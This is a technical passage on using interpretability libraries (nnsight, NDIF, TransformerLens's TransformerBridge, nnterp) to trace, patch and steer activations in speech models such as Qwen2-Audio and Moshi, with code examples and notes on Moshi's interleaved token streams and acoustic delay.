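Execution order also matters for gradients. Within the tracing block, the user must first request the activation, then compute a score from the model's output, and then open a second block with `score.backward()`, where the activation's `.grad` is available. This is enough for attribution patching. Requesting the layer for the first time inside the backward block is too late and fails.

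If the tracing block requests a module that the model never calls, the request is still pending when the forward pass ends, and nnsight reports an error. A plain hook would give no warning.

When a researcher only needs a middle layer, `tracer.stop()` ends the forward pass there. NDIF says this is typically two to five times faster for large models. `tracer.cache()` saves the outputs of a list of modules without a separate line for each.

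### Operations inside a module

nnsight's `.source` gets to many of the values inside a module that plain hooks miss. It rewrites the module's `forward` method so that each function call has a name and its own input and output. `print(module.source)` shows the names. A block can then read or change the result of a softmax call in the same way as a layer's output.

FlashAttention is a single call that doesn't expose the attention weights, so a researcher who wants them still has to load the model with eager attention. Residual additions aren't function calls, but the sum is usually available as the input of the next normalization module.

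### Several inputs in one pass

An invoke is a block inside a trace with its own input. The convenience classes combine the inputs of all the invokes into one batch, run the model once, and give each invoke only its own rows:

```python
with model.trace() as tracer:
    with tracer.invoke("She sounded happy"):
        happy = model.transformer.h[6].output[:, -1].save()
    with tracer.invoke("She sounded sad"):
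        sad = model.transformer.h[6].output[:, -1].save()
```

The difference between `happy` and `sad` could serve as a simple steering vector. Each invoke has its own worker thread, so the ordering rule applies separately to each. An invoke with no input operates on the whole batch, which is useful for a second set of requests that would be out of order in the first.

Splitting the batch this way assumes that the first dimension of each activation has one row per input. That's a safe assumption in most text models. In an audio model, however, the encoder may have one row per clip, and a prompt can contain two clips, so the encoder's rows may not match the prompts. A user who relies on invokes should check the shape of the activations each invoke receives.

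### Generation and the iteration counter

`model.generate()` opens the same kind of block around a whole generation, and `tracer.result` holds the final tokens. To reach the individual steps, the block loops over `tracer.iter`:

```python
import nnsight

with model.generate("The speaker sounds", max_new_tokens=20) as tracer:
    states = nnsight.save([])
    for step in tracer.iter[:20]:
        states.append(model.transformer.h[6].output[:, -1].cpu())
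```

(Code from late 2025 writes `with tracer.iter[:20]:` instead of the `for` loop.)

An iteration is one call of a module. In step 0 of the loop, a request for layer 6 returns that layer's first output since the trace began, and in step 1 it returns the second. The older `.next()` method also advances a request by one call. For a text model, each iteration also corresponds to one generated token, although the first processes the whole prompt.

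nnsight counts calls separately for each module, and the counts can differ. Qwen2-Audio's encoder runs once, when the model reads the prompt, while its language model runs for every generated token. If the loop requests the encoder's output, step 0 works, but step 1 waits for a second call that never comes. The request for the encoder has to go before the loop. In Moshi, a layer of the depth transformer adds eight to its count for every frame, so its iterations are codebooks rather than frames.

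A similar problem affects loops without an upper limit. With `tracer.iter[:]`, the worker thread can't detect that the model has produced its last token, so it requests one more step and waits. When the model finishes, nnsight shuts down the waiting thread, so the code after the loop never runs and the variables it should have created don't exist. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) mentions a warning about this in the January documentation, and the current guide recommends a bounded range.

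A bound on the loop only helps if the model takes that many steps. If the model stops after 12 tokens and the loop is set to 20, the thread waits for the thirteenth. Setting Transformers' `min_new_tokens` equal to `max_new_tokens` forces the full length. Alternatively, the code after the loop can go in a separate invoke with no input, which has its own thread.

### What version 0.8.4 supports for audio

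nnsight 0.8.4 comes with wrappers for Hugging Face models, for diffusion models and for the inference server vLLM. Its guide shows `TransformersModel` with text prompts only, and it doesn't mention audio or audio processors, the objects that turn a recording into model inputs. The base class, `NNsight`, accepts any PyTorch module. So nnsight can reach the activations of an audio model, but users should expect to prepare the inputs themselves.

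nnsight's automated tests probably don't cover audio either. In version 0.5.14, released in January 2026, NDIF cut them to two files, `test_lm.py` and `test_tiny.py`, which, judging by their names, test a language model and a toy network.

NDIF published the closest official example with version 0.5.8 in October 2025. It traces Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes in images and text. The example loads the model and its processor from Transformers, wraps the model in `NNsight`, and passes the processor's output to `generate()`. The same release made `tracer.result` work for any method of a wrapped model, which matters for speech models because many don't generate through `forward()`.

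Outside language models, *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) uses nnsight on a transformer that takes in data points and outputs the formula behind them. The researchers patched components at the step where the model was about to produce a particular operator, such as a sine. In one variant, they replaced each component's activation with its average over 1,000 equations from the training data. This is good evidence that nnsight can access activations even when the input isn't text. None of the speech studies covered so far mention using nnsight.

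### Tracing Qwen2-Audio

The image example needs only a small change to work with Qwen2-Audio. The model's encoder takes mel spectrograms (pictures of the sound's energy at each frequency over time), according to NVIDIA's *bridge.models.qwen_audio.modeling_qwen2_audio*. The user supplies a text prompt with a placeholder where the recording belongs, and the recording at the sampling rate the encoder requires. The Transformers processor converts these into token IDs, spectrograms and masks.

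The following code repeats Chen, Huang and Lee's patching experiment, with all three runs in one batch:

```python
processor = AutoProcessor.from_pretrained(name)
hf_model = Qwen2AudioForConditionalGeneration.from_pretrained(
    name, dtype=torch.bfloat16, device_map="cuda:0")
hf_model.requires_grad_(False)
lm = NNsight(hf_model)

rate = processor.feature_extractor.sampling_rate
clip, _ = librosa.load("clip.wav", sr=rate)
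silence = np.zeros_like(clip)

inputs = processor(text=[prompt] * 3, audio=[clip, silence, silence],
                   sampling_rate=rate, return_tensors="pt", padding=True)
inputs = inputs.to("cuda:0", torch.bfloat16)
ids = inputs.pop("input_ids")
text_pos = torch.where(ids[0] != audio_id)[0]

with lm.trace(ids, **inputs):
    h = lm.language_model.model.layers[16].output
    h[2, text_pos] = h[0, text_pos]
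    scores = lm.output.logits[:, -1].save()
```

In `scores`, row 0 is the clean run, row 1 the corrupted run and row 2 the patched run. These rows give every probability needed to compute the recovery rate for layer 16. A loop over layers would give the whole curve with one forward pass per layer.

Several details are easy to get wrong:

- **The audio argument.** The code in FriendliAI's *Qwen2 Audio 7B Instruct* passes recordings as `audios`, but newer versions of Transformers call the argument `audio`. Checking that the processor's output includes `input_features` confirms that the recording got through.
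- **Audio positions.** The processor repeats the placeholder token (number `audio_id` in the code) once for every vector from the encoder. There are about 25 vectors per second, so a ten-second clip takes up about 250 positions. Clips of different lengths move the text after them, and then row 2 would receive activations from the wrong positions.
- **Positional input.** Like NDIF's image example, the code passes the token numbers by position and everything else by name. nnsight can treat a trace with no positional input as one that will get its inputs from invokes.
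- **Module names.** The path to the language model's layers depends on the Transformers version. `print(lm)` shows the right one.

To generate an answer, the user calls `lm.generate(ids, max_new_tokens=50, **inputs)` in place of `lm.trace` and reads `tracer.result`.

The base class can't merge the inputs of several invokes. Letting the processor build the batch, as above, avoids the problem. A group that wants separate invokes for audio can write a subclass with its own methods for preparing and combining inputs, including padding for recordings of different lengths. That's probably only worth doing for a tool that many people will use.

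### Tracing Moshi

Moshi takes more work because its input isn't a prompt. For a recorded conversation, the Transformers version's `forward()` needs one text token per frame and eight audio tokens per frame for each speaker:

```python
moshi = NNsight(hf_moshi)

with moshi.trace(text_ids, user_audio_codes=user,
                 moshi_audio_codes=own):
    h = moshi.decoder.model.layers[16].output.save()
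```

The result has one vector per frame. The run is teacher-forced, meaning the model's input is the given recording instead of its own output, so one forward pass covers the whole conversation and the iteration counter isn't needed.

Mimi can produce the audio tokens from two separate recordings, one per speaker, but the text tokens are harder to get. If Moshi produced the conversation, the researcher can save them during generation. For a conversation between two people, someone has to transcribe the speaker who takes Moshi's role, find when each word starts, put its tokens in the matching frames and fill the rest with padding. The one-frame delay between Moshi's semantic and acoustic tokens also has to match the delay used in training. A mistake in any of these steps won't necessarily raise an error.

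Requests for the depth transformer's activations fail in this trace because, in the Transformers version, `forward()` runs it only when the caller also supplies target tokens for text and audio, as in training.

Free-running generation with live user audio requires Kyutai's own code. Its `LMGen` object has a `step` method that takes the user's eight tokens for one frame, runs the backbone and the depth transformer, and returns Moshi's tokens. nnsight can trace `step` directly, since it can trace methods other than `forward()`, but each frame would need a new trace, and nnsight would have to process the traced block's source code each time. In December 2025, NDIF added a `TRACE_CACHING` setting for traces inside loops, which reduces this overhead.

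For recorded user audio, it's simpler to put the loop inside a small module and trace that once. A wrapper along these lines should work:

```python
class Conversation(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, lm_gen):
        super().__init__()
        self.lm_gen = lm_gen

    def forward(self, user_codes):           # [1, 8, frames]
        with self.lm_gen.streaming(1):
            return [self.lm_gen.step(user_codes[..., t:t + 1])
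                    for t in range(user_codes.shape[-1])]

conv = NNsight(Conversation(lm_gen))
layer = conv.lm_gen.lm_model.transformer.layers[16]
n = user_codes.shape[-1]

with conv.trace(user_codes) as tracer:
    states = nnsight.save([])
    for step in tracer.iter[:n]:
        states.append(layer.output.cpu())
```

The backbone runs once per frame, so each iteration of `layer` is one frame. Replacing the loop with `tracer.iter[100:125]` and adding a vector to `layer.output` would steer two seconds of the conversation. The user has to turn off Kyutai's CUDA graphs first, because they replay GPU operations without running the Python code that triggers hooks.

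Batching is fairly easy for Moshi if the recordings have the same length. Every input has one column per frame, so the user can stack conversations along the first dimension. Shorter recordings need padding frames at the end, which the analysis should exclude.

### Running a trace on NDIF's servers

Adding `remote=True` to a trace sends the block to NDIF, which runs it on a copy of the model already in memory and returns the saved values. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the service because interpretability research lagged behind the best open models. They surveyed 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a general knowledge test. With NDIF, many researchers can share one loaded model without waiting for the weights to load. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a system that spreads a model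 over volunteers' computers, the two took similar time for ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster for interventions.

According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free, runs on H200 and A40 GPUs at the University of Illinois, and is open to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. *The Fabric* doesn't name any audio models. Researchers can check what is currently available with the library's `ndif_status()` and `is_model_running()` functions.

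Even if NDIF hosted Moshi, the `Conversation` wrapper above wouldn't run there unmodified, because the service works with models it has already loaded and the wrapper exists only on the user's machine. Moshi and Qwen2-Audio each fit on a single large GPU, so remote access would help more with a model as large as Muse-Spark-Open. Remote traces also benefit from reducing activations inside the block, for example by averaging over frames, because everything saved has to travel over the network.

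## TransformerLens: standard hook points through adapters

nnsight keeps each model's own module names, so a script written for one model may need new paths for the next. TransformerLens is an open-source library that gives every supported model the same hook points. For example, `blocks.6.hook_out` is the output of layer 6 (counting from 0) in GPT-2, Llama and Qwen2-Audio alike. Neel Nanda created the library after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, out of frustration with the open-source tools of the time, according to TransformerLens's README.

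### One implementation for every model

Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens were built around `HookedTransformer`, a complete transformer class written for the library. To support a new model, developers converted its weights to the library's format and added any missing normalization, position encoding or attention variant to the shared code. TransformerLens then ran the weights with this shared code instead of the model's original code.

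The advantage was that the library controlled the whole forward pass. Its developers could put a hook point between any two operations, including places that plain PyTorch hooks can't reach, such as the attention scores before the softmax.

In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls the work of rewriting each architecture the biggest pain point of the library's first two versions. Any difference between the library's version of a model and Hugging Face's was a possible bug, and support for new models lagged behind the field. Moshi would have needed a rewritten backbone and depth transformer, plus a rewritten Mimi for anyone who wanted hook points in the codec.

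`HookedTransformer` also changed the weights when it loaded a model. Layer normalization turns an activation $x$ into a normalized version $n(x)$, multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned offset $\beta$. The next linear layer then applies its own weights $W$ and bias $b$. "Folding" moves the scale and offset into the linear layer:

$$W(\gamma \odot n(x) + \beta) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,n(x) + (W\beta + b).$$

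The library also centred the weights that write to the residual stream, the running activation to which each layer adds its output. This removes a component that layer normalization discards anyway. Both changes make the logit lens easier to interpret without affecting the model's predictions. But centring changes the activations, so a probe or steering vector from `HookedTransformer` may not fit the original model.

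### TransformerBridge wraps the original model

Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, replaces this approach with `TransformerBridge`, which runs Hugging Face's own implementation. An architecture adapter maps the model's modules to standard components: embedding, blocks (the library's word for layers), attention, feed-forward, normalization and output layer. Loading a model goes roughly like this:

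1. The library reads the model's Hugging Face configuration and picks the adapter for its architecture.
2. Hugging Face's code loads the model.
3. The adapter applies any fixes the model needs. In Falcon, for instance, it replaces an in-place addition that would interfere with backward hooks.
4. The bridge wraps each mapped module in a component with a `hook_in` and a `hook_out`.

The weights stay as Hugging Face published them, unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()` to get the old processing. These are some of the hook points that TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists:

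| Hook point | Activation | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| `embed.hook_out` | Token embeddings | batch, position, width |
| `blocks.{i}.hook_in` | Residual stream entering layer *i* | batch, position, width |
| `blocks.{i}.hook_out` | Residual stream leaving layer *i* | batch, position, width |
| `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_attn_scores` | Attention scores before the softmax | batch, head, position, position |
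| `unembed.hook_out` | Scores for the next token | batch, position, vocabulary |

The following code captures one layer of Qwen2-Audio and then steers it. The variables `name`, `ids` and `inputs` are the same as in the nnsight example.

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    name, device="cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16)
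point = "blocks.16.hook_out"

logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(ids, names_filter=point, **inputs)

def steer(h, hook):
    return h + alpha * v

steered = bridge.run_with_hooks(ids, fwd_hooks=[(point, steer)], **inputs)
```

The official examples use text, but the bridge passes extra arguments to the underlying model, so the spectrograms in `inputs` should reach it. `run_with_hooks` removes its hooks afterwards, so they don't affect later runs. Passing token IDs instead of a string avoids a common position error, because the bridge adds a start token to strings by default.

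Adapters also handle unusual weight layouts. CodeGen, a text model for writing code, computes its queries, keys and values in one fused projection. The projection's rows come in four partitions, each in the order query, value, key. The adapter separates them correctly, but a researcher who hooked the projection directly and assumed the usual order of query, key, value would mix up keys and values.

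Attention is an important exception to running the original code. For many models, the bridge recomputes it with its own code to expose attention scores. When an architecture's attention is too unusual for that, the adapter keeps Hugging Face's calculation and usually exposes only the projections around it.

Hugging Face's code also controls the loop over layers. The bridge can stop at a chosen layer but can't start from one, so a patching experiment has to run the early layers every time.

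### How many models it supports

Larson reports that version 3.0 launched with 48 architectures and 9,000 models, up from about two dozen model families at the 2.0 release. The project's repository page from later in the summer, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, lists more than 140 architecture families and 15,000 models. The exact model count on 7 July 2026 was 15,585.

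These are models whose architecture has an adapter. The maintainers had verified 1,109 of them, or about 7%.

Much of the growth came from one set of changes in July, which lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a co-author. Some of the new adapters needed very little code. For example, the speech recognition model GLM-ASR has the same module layout as Qwen2-Audio, so its adapter reuses Qwen2-Audio's mapping unchanged.

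### Audio support stops at text output

| Model | Output | TransformerLens support |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | Activations or character scores | `HookedAudioEncoder` and an adapter |
| Audio Spectrogram Transformer | Sound categories | Adapter |
| Qwen2-Audio | Text | Adapter, July 2026 |
| GLM-ASR | Text | Adapter, July 2026 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo | Text | Adapters, July 2026 |
| Whisper | Text | None listed |
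| Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni | Text and speech | None listed |
| Moshi | Text and speech | None listed |

The first two are encoders. HuBERT turns a waveform into one vector for each short stretch of audio, and researchers use it as a starting point for other speech systems. `HookedAudioEncoder`, an older class in the style of `HookedTransformer`, reimplements HuBERT's transformer layers, so its hook points start after HuBERT's convolutional front end. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedAudioEncoder module*, it takes either 16 kHz audio or vectors that have already gone through that front end, and returns the final hidden states.

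TransformerLens' newer adapter, in the `transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.hubert` module, wraps Hugging Face's HuBERT. It also supports the version with an extra output layer for transcription, but has generation turned off.

The Audio Spectrogram Transformer treats a spectrogram as an image and classifies the sound with a vision transformer, according to Hugging Face's *Audio Spectrogram Transformer (fine-tuned on AudioSet)*. According to TransformerLens, its maintainers verified a few of these models in the summer of 2026.

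Qwen2-Audio and similar models generate only text. Their adapters provide standard hook points for the language model but treat the audio encoder as a single component. To repeat the experiments in *Beyond Transcription* on individual encoder layers, a researcher would need plain hooks on `bridge.original_model`, the Hugging Face model inside the bridge.

The adapter list in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* predates July, and HuBERT is the only audio model among its 53 entries. Neither that list nor the notes on the July additions include Moshi, any omni model, or Whisper as a standalone model. Support changes quickly, so it's worth calling `TransformerBridge.check_model_support()` with the model's name to see whether the installed version supports it.

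### What an adapter for Moshi would need

Because TransformerLens documents no Moshi adapter, the following mapping is an analysis based on the bridge's components and Moshi's architecture.

| Part of Moshi | Closest standard component | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 17 embedding tables | `embed` | The bridge expects one table |
| 32 backbone layers | `blocks` | None |
| Text output layer | `unembed` | None, for text |
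| 6 depth transformer layers | A second list of blocks | Different width, several runs per frame, separate weights for each codebook |
| 8 audio output layers | None | `unembed` is one layer with one vocabulary |
| Mimi | A single component, or left out | Separate encode and decode steps |

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* defines `W_E` as a single embedding matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Moshi has 17 embedding tables, one for text and 16 for audio, and token 500 means something different in each. The adapter could give each table its own hook point, which would let a researcher change the user's audio embeddings without changing Moshi's. The sum of the 17 vectors would still be available as `blocks.0.hook_in`.

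The adapter for Qwen3-VL, an image and text model that adds image features to the residual stream at several layers, provides a precedent. The addition happens inside Hugging Face's code, where the bridge has no hook point, so the adapter instead wraps each module that produces the features.

The bridge's configuration has one width, one number of layers and one number of attention heads, but Moshi's two transformers differ in width and number of layers. The library already supports models with two stacks of layers, such as Blenderbot, a chatbot with 2 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers. Blenderbot's configuration gives only the decoder's number of layers. Each Blenderbot stack processes a whole sequence, whereas Moshi's depth transformer runs repeatedly within each frame, so the adapter would have to label those runs by frame and codebook.

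Kyutai gave the depth transformer separate linear-layer weights for each codebook, so properties such as `W_Q`, which stacks the query weights of all layers, would need an extra dimension. Code that expects the standard shape would fail.

In an adapter for Moshi, `W_U`, the matrix used by the logit lens, would be the text output layer. The adapter would also need a new property containing the eight output matrices for audio tokens, and a rule for choosing among them.

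**Generation and the codec.** The bridge's `generate()` samples one token per step, but Moshi needs a text token and eight audio tokens. The adapter would probably turn generation off, as HuBERT's does, and leave it to Moshi's own code. Mimi, Moshi's codec, could stay outside the bridge, as the image tokenizer does for Emu3, a model that generates text and images as tokens. Emu3's adapter omits the tokenizer because it has no `forward` method, only `encode` and `decode`.

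A backbone-only adapter would be far easier to write, because Hugging Face's class for the backbone is an ordinary transformer. A researcher would add up the 17 embeddings, run the backbone on the result, and get standard hook points for all 32 layers. That would be enough to probe for turn-taking or apply the logit lens to Moshi's text, but not to study how the model picks audio tokens.

It might also be possible to wrap Kyutai's streaming code, since the bridge's constructor accepts any PyTorch module, along with an adapter and a tokenizer. Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*, the project's funding proposal, set the goal of loading any PyTorch module by configuring one file, whether or not the model is on Hugging Face.

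### Testing that the wrapped model matches the original

A wrapper can change a model by mistake. The parity test checks for this by giving the same input to the original model and the wrapped one, then taking the largest difference between their outputs:

$$\delta = \max_i \left| f_{\text{original}}(x)_i - f_{\text{wrapped}}(x)_i \right|.$$

If the wrapper only reads activations, $\delta$ should be zero. Small differences can also come from rounding, for example if the two versions use different attention code. For Qwen2-Audio, the test is short:

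```python
with torch.no_grad():
    reference = hf_model(input_ids=ids, **inputs).logits
    bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
        name, hf_model=hf_model, dtype=torch.bfloat16)
    wrapped = bridge(ids, **inputs)

print((reference - wrapped).abs().max())
```

The reference run comes first because the bridge inserts its wrappers into the loaded model. Loading `hf_model` with eager attention removes one source of rounding differences.

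TransformerLens's verification suite runs a broader version of this test in phases. Phase 1 compares the wrapped model and its components with the originals. Phase 2 tests hooks, caching and generation, and phase 3 tests the model after weight processing. Phase 4 scores the quality of generated English text, and phase 7 covers multimodal input.

The suite and the tests around it have caught serious errors. The bridge's attention code for the text model ERNIE 4.5 used the wrong form of position encoding, which shifted the output scores by up to 13.6. Another bug left the wrappers in training mode, so any model with dropout (random zeroing of activations, meant only for training) gave different outputs on each run.

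A pass can still be misleading. Many of the July tests used tiny models with random weights to save time and memory. The adapter for Arcee's Trinity models passed on one of these tiny models, but on a real 6-billion-parameter model, weight processing raised the loss (the model's average prediction error) from 2.34 to 10.87, even though phases 1, 2 and 4 passed. In another case, the maintainers missed errors in two model families because they ran the suite with an option that skipped the only comparisons using compatibility mode.

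Audio has even less test coverage. A tiny version of Qwen2-Audio matched the original exactly, but on text input. The component tests skip the audio encoder because it needs a spectrogram of 3,000 frames and the suite supplies inputs shaped like text. TransformerLens later marked the full 7-billion-parameter model as verified, though the notes don't list a test with sound. Text tests had already missed a fault in the wrapper code shared by image and audio encoders. The fault raised an error once someone ran a model with real images. Researchers should therefore run the parity test with a recording before trusting results from Qwen2-Audio.

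An adapter can get a perfect score even if its hook points have the wrong names. If it labelled Moshi's depth layers as `blocks`, the outputs would still match exactly, because the wrappers pass every activation through unchanged. Checking each activation's shape and how often its hook fires would expose that mistake.

### nnterp: standard names for nnsight

nnterp applies the same idea to nnsight with much less machinery. Its `StandardizedTransformer` class renames a model's modules to `embed_tokens`, `layers`, `self_attn`, `mlp`, `ln_final` and `lm_head`, and leaves the tracing to nnsight. Inside a trace, `layers_output[16]` reads or sets the output of layer 16 in any supported model. There are also ready-made functions for steering, skipping layers, the logit lens and decoding activations with Patchscopes.

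By default, nnterp checks the renaming when it loads a model. It can also detect whether layers return tensors or tuples, an ambiguity that causes trouble with plain hooks. If the user asks for attention probabilities, it tests that they add up to 1. Unlike comparing final outputs, this test helps check what the activation represents.

Like TransformerBridge, nnterp assumes one embedding module, one stack of layers and one output layer, so it has no standard place for Moshi's depth transformer. Its `ModuleAccessor` class is more flexible because it can find modules by their standard names in an ordinary Hugging Face model. Since Moshi's backbone has a conventional layout, `ModuleAccessor(hf_moshi.decoder).get_layers()` should return its 32 layers, which can then be given plain hooks. Models with unusual module names need a `RenameConfig`, a short list that matches those names to the standard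 ones.

### Standard names or the model's own

Standard names help most when comparing models. Chen, Huang and Lee patched every layer of five audio models. If all five had adapters, one loop over `blocks.{i}.hook_out` would cover them, and "layer 16" would mean the same thing in each. Other researchers could rerun the experiment on a new model by changing the model name. Adapters also save each group from working out details such as CodeGen's weight order, and everyone who uses the library gets its bug fixes.

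On the other hand, a model's own module tree is available as soon as its developers release the code. The tree includes the codec, the depth transformer and the vocoder. A plain hook on one of these modules doesn't replace any of the model's calculations. The module names also match the code researchers have to read anyway to learn when each module runs.

Standard names can make different activations look equivalent. *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid` as older names for `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out`. In `HookedTransformer`, `hook_attn_out` was the attention module's output, and `hook_resid_mid` was the residual stream after adding that output. In models that normalize before the feed-forward module, users who want the residual stream at that point can take `blocks.{i}.ln2.hook_in`.

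The bridge is a good choice for work on the language model in Qwen2-Audio and its relatives, especially across several models. Native access is more practical today for Moshi and the omni models, because their most interesting parts have no standard names and an adapter's author would have to invent conventions that no existing analysis code uses.

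## Several token streams in one timestep

Whichever library attaches the hook, an activation from Moshi's backbone covers three streams at once: the user's audio, Moshi's audio and Moshi's text. The mixing happens before the first layer. If $V_{s-1,k}$ is token $k$ of the previous step and $E_k$ is the embedding table for that kind of token, the backbone's input at step $s$ is

$$x_s=\sum_{k=1}^{17}E_k[V_{s-1,k}]=\underbrace{E_1[V_{s-1,1}]}_{\text{Moshi's text}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=2}^{9}E_k[V_{s-1,k}]}_{\text{Moshi's audio}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=10}^{17}E_k[V_{s-1,k}]}_{\text{user's audio}}.$$

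Défossez and colleagues order each speaker's eight audio tokens with the semantic token first, then the seven acoustic tokens. Every table has rows of 4,096 numbers, so $x_s$ is a single vector of that length, as is each layer's output for that step.

This vector sums the embeddings of all 17 tokens, so no part of it encodes only the user. The sum may well preserve the user's information, since 17 tokens carry only about 191 bits and the vector can hold far more. A linear probe could therefore learn to pick out one speaker. But when speakers take strict turns, the user talks exactly when Moshi is silent, so a probe for "the user is speaking" can also score well by detecting Moshi's silence. Only frames where both speak or neither does can distinguish these two kinds of probe, so the test set needs many such frames.

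### The acoustic delay

The tokens in one step don't all describe the same 80 milliseconds. Write $A_{t,q}$ for the token from codebook $q$ that describes audio frame $t$. For each speaker, step $s$ contains

$$A_{s,1}\ \text{(semantic)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{s-\tau,q}\ \text{ for } q=2,\dots,8\ \text{(acoustic)}.$$

Kyutai delayed the acoustic tokens by $\tau = 2$ steps in pretraining and $\tau = 1$ step afterwards. The delay made generation more stable because the backbone has already processed a frame's semantic token when the model predicts that frame's acoustic tokens.

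Suppose the user is silent in frame 1 and says "no" in frames 2 and 3:

| Step | User's semantic token | User's seven acoustic tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frame 1, silence | None yet |
| 2 | Frame 2, "n" | Frame 1, silence |
| 3 | Frame 3, "o" | Frame 2, "n" |

Step 2 combines the start of a word with the acoustic detail of the silence before it, and the acoustic detail for frame 3 only arrives in step 4. If a researcher trains a probe for the user's pitch and labels step 2 with the pitch in frame 2, the label won't match the acoustic tokens in that step, which come from frame 1, before the user made a sound. Labels for acoustic properties should therefore come from one frame earlier than labels for words.

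The delay also affects patching. Replacing all eight of the user's tokens at step 2 with tokens from another recording changes the semantic token of frame 2 but the acoustic tokens of frame 1. To replace all of frame 2, a researcher has to patch the semantic token at step 2 and the acoustic tokens at step 3. This offset hardly matters over a window of several seconds, but it can ruin a single-frame experiment.

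Indexing can cause a second off-by-one error. In the paper's notation, $z_s$ predicts step $s$, so its latest input is step $s-1$, whereas in most code position $i$ takes in step $i$ and predicts step $i+1$. A quick check on the whole layout is to run the same conversation with and without the shift and compare the average loss on the text tokens, which should be lower for the correct layout.

### Editing one stream

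Adding a vector $v$ to the output of one of the user's embedding tables doesn't steer only the user's stream. The backbone receives only the sum of the 17 terms, $x_s$, so adding $v$ to any one of them gives it the same input, $x_s+v$.

An edit belongs to one stream only if it takes out that stream's old contribution:

$$x'_s = x_s+\sum_{k=10}^{17}\big(E_k[V'_{s-1,k}]-E_k[V_{s-1,k}]\big),$$

where $V'$ holds the replacement tokens for the user. In a teacher-forced run, the simplest way to do this is to pass different user tokens to the model, with no hook at all. Hooks on the embedding tables are useful for edits that tokens can't express, such as fading the user out by degrees. This code does so for two seconds in Transformers' version of Moshi, where the user's tables come after Moshi's eight:

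```python
tables = hf_moshi.embed_tokens[8:]        # the user's eight codebooks

with torch.no_grad():
    quiet = [table(quiet_codes[:, k]) for k, table in enumerate(tables)]

def fade(q, start, stop):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        output = output.clone()
        output[:, start:stop] += beta * (q[:, start:stop] - output[:, start:stop])
        return output
    return hook

handles = []
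for k, table in enumerate(tables):
    delay = 0 if k == 0 else 1
    handles.append(table.register_forward_hook(
        fade(quiet[k], 100 + delay, 125 + delay)))
```

With `beta = 0` the user's audio is unchanged, and with `beta = 1` it is silent. `quiet_codes` comes from encoding a quiet recording of the same length with Mimi and applying the same delay. A real recording is better than repeating one token because Moshi has no dedicated "silence" token. When Moshi is silent, its audio tokens vary and decode into a nearly silent waveform.

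Researchers can also compute the sum themselves because, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the model accepts an `inputs_embeds` tensor in place of tokens.

None of this is possible deeper in the backbone, where the layers have already combined the streams. The nearest equivalent is to run the model twice with different user audio and the same Moshi tokens. The difference between the two activations at a given layer is the effect of the user's stream there.

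### Frames, words and overlapping speakers

Kyutai aligned Moshi's text with its audio using word timestamps from the speech recognition model Whisper. If a word starts $t$ seconds into a recording, its first text token goes in frame $\lfloor 12.5\,t\rfloor$, counting from 0, and its other tokens go in the frames that follow. Padding tokens fill any frames left before the next word, except the last, which holds an end-of-padding token.

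A word's text tokens usually end before its audio does. If Moshi says "banana" from 2.00 to 2.45 seconds and the word has two text tokens, they go in frames 25 and 26, while the audio continues into frame 30. A researcher who reads activations only at frames with a text token would miss four of the word's six frames.

The user's speech has no text stream, so the researcher has to transcribe it with a speech recognizer that outputs word timestamps. This requires separate recordings of the two speakers, because a recognizer will garble words that overlap in a single channel. Word boundaries rarely coincide with frame boundaries, so for claims about exact frames, it's safer to synthesize the user's speech and insert it at a multiple of 1,920 samples, the length of one frame.

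Overlapping speech makes activation patching harder. Défossez and colleagues cite an estimate that it makes up 10 to 20% of speaking time in natural conversation. In frames where both speakers talk, an activation patched from a donor run carries both speakers' words into the other run. If the runs differ in what both Moshi and the user said, either difference could cause a change in the output.

A valid pair therefore keeps everything except the user's words the same. Moshi's audio and text tokens should match in every frame up to the point of measurement, and the user's two utterances should start in the same frame and last equally long. Fixing the random seed isn't enough, because different user audio changes the probabilities Moshi samples from, and free-running generations soon differ. The researcher can instead save Moshi's tokens from one run and use them with both utterances.

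For example, the user could interrupt with "Bicycle has two wheels, right?" in one run and "Banana has two wheels, right?" in the other. The audio after the first word should be identical in both runs. The outcome is the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" at the first text token of Moshi's answer. If patching an activation from the first-word frames changes this difference, that activation carried information about the word.

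Recordings from a real microphone can spoil such a pair, because the user's channel may pick up Moshi's voice from the loudspeaker. Clean user audio avoids this echo. In the last training stage, Kyutai taught Moshi to handle it by adding a faint copy of Moshi's voice to the user's audio in 30% of examples, delayed by 100 to 500 milliseconds.

### Choosing a vocabulary for the logit lens

The logit lens requires choosing an output matrix, and that choice determines what the resulting probabilities mean. A softmax sums to 1 over the vocabulary it covers, so with the text output matrix, all the probability goes to text tokens even if the activation contains only sound.

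| Model | Output layers that fit the backbone | What the lens can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved speech-text models | One for speech and text together | Speech tokens with text tokens |
| MOSS-TTS | One for text and one per codebook | Tokens within each vocabulary |
| Moshi | One for text | Text tokens only |

Like Moshi, the text-to-speech model MOSS-TTS adds text and codebook embeddings together, but it differs in returning a separate set of scores from the text head and from each codebook's head (*MOSS-TTS / modeling_moss_tts.py*). A researcher can apply any of those heads to an earlier layer.

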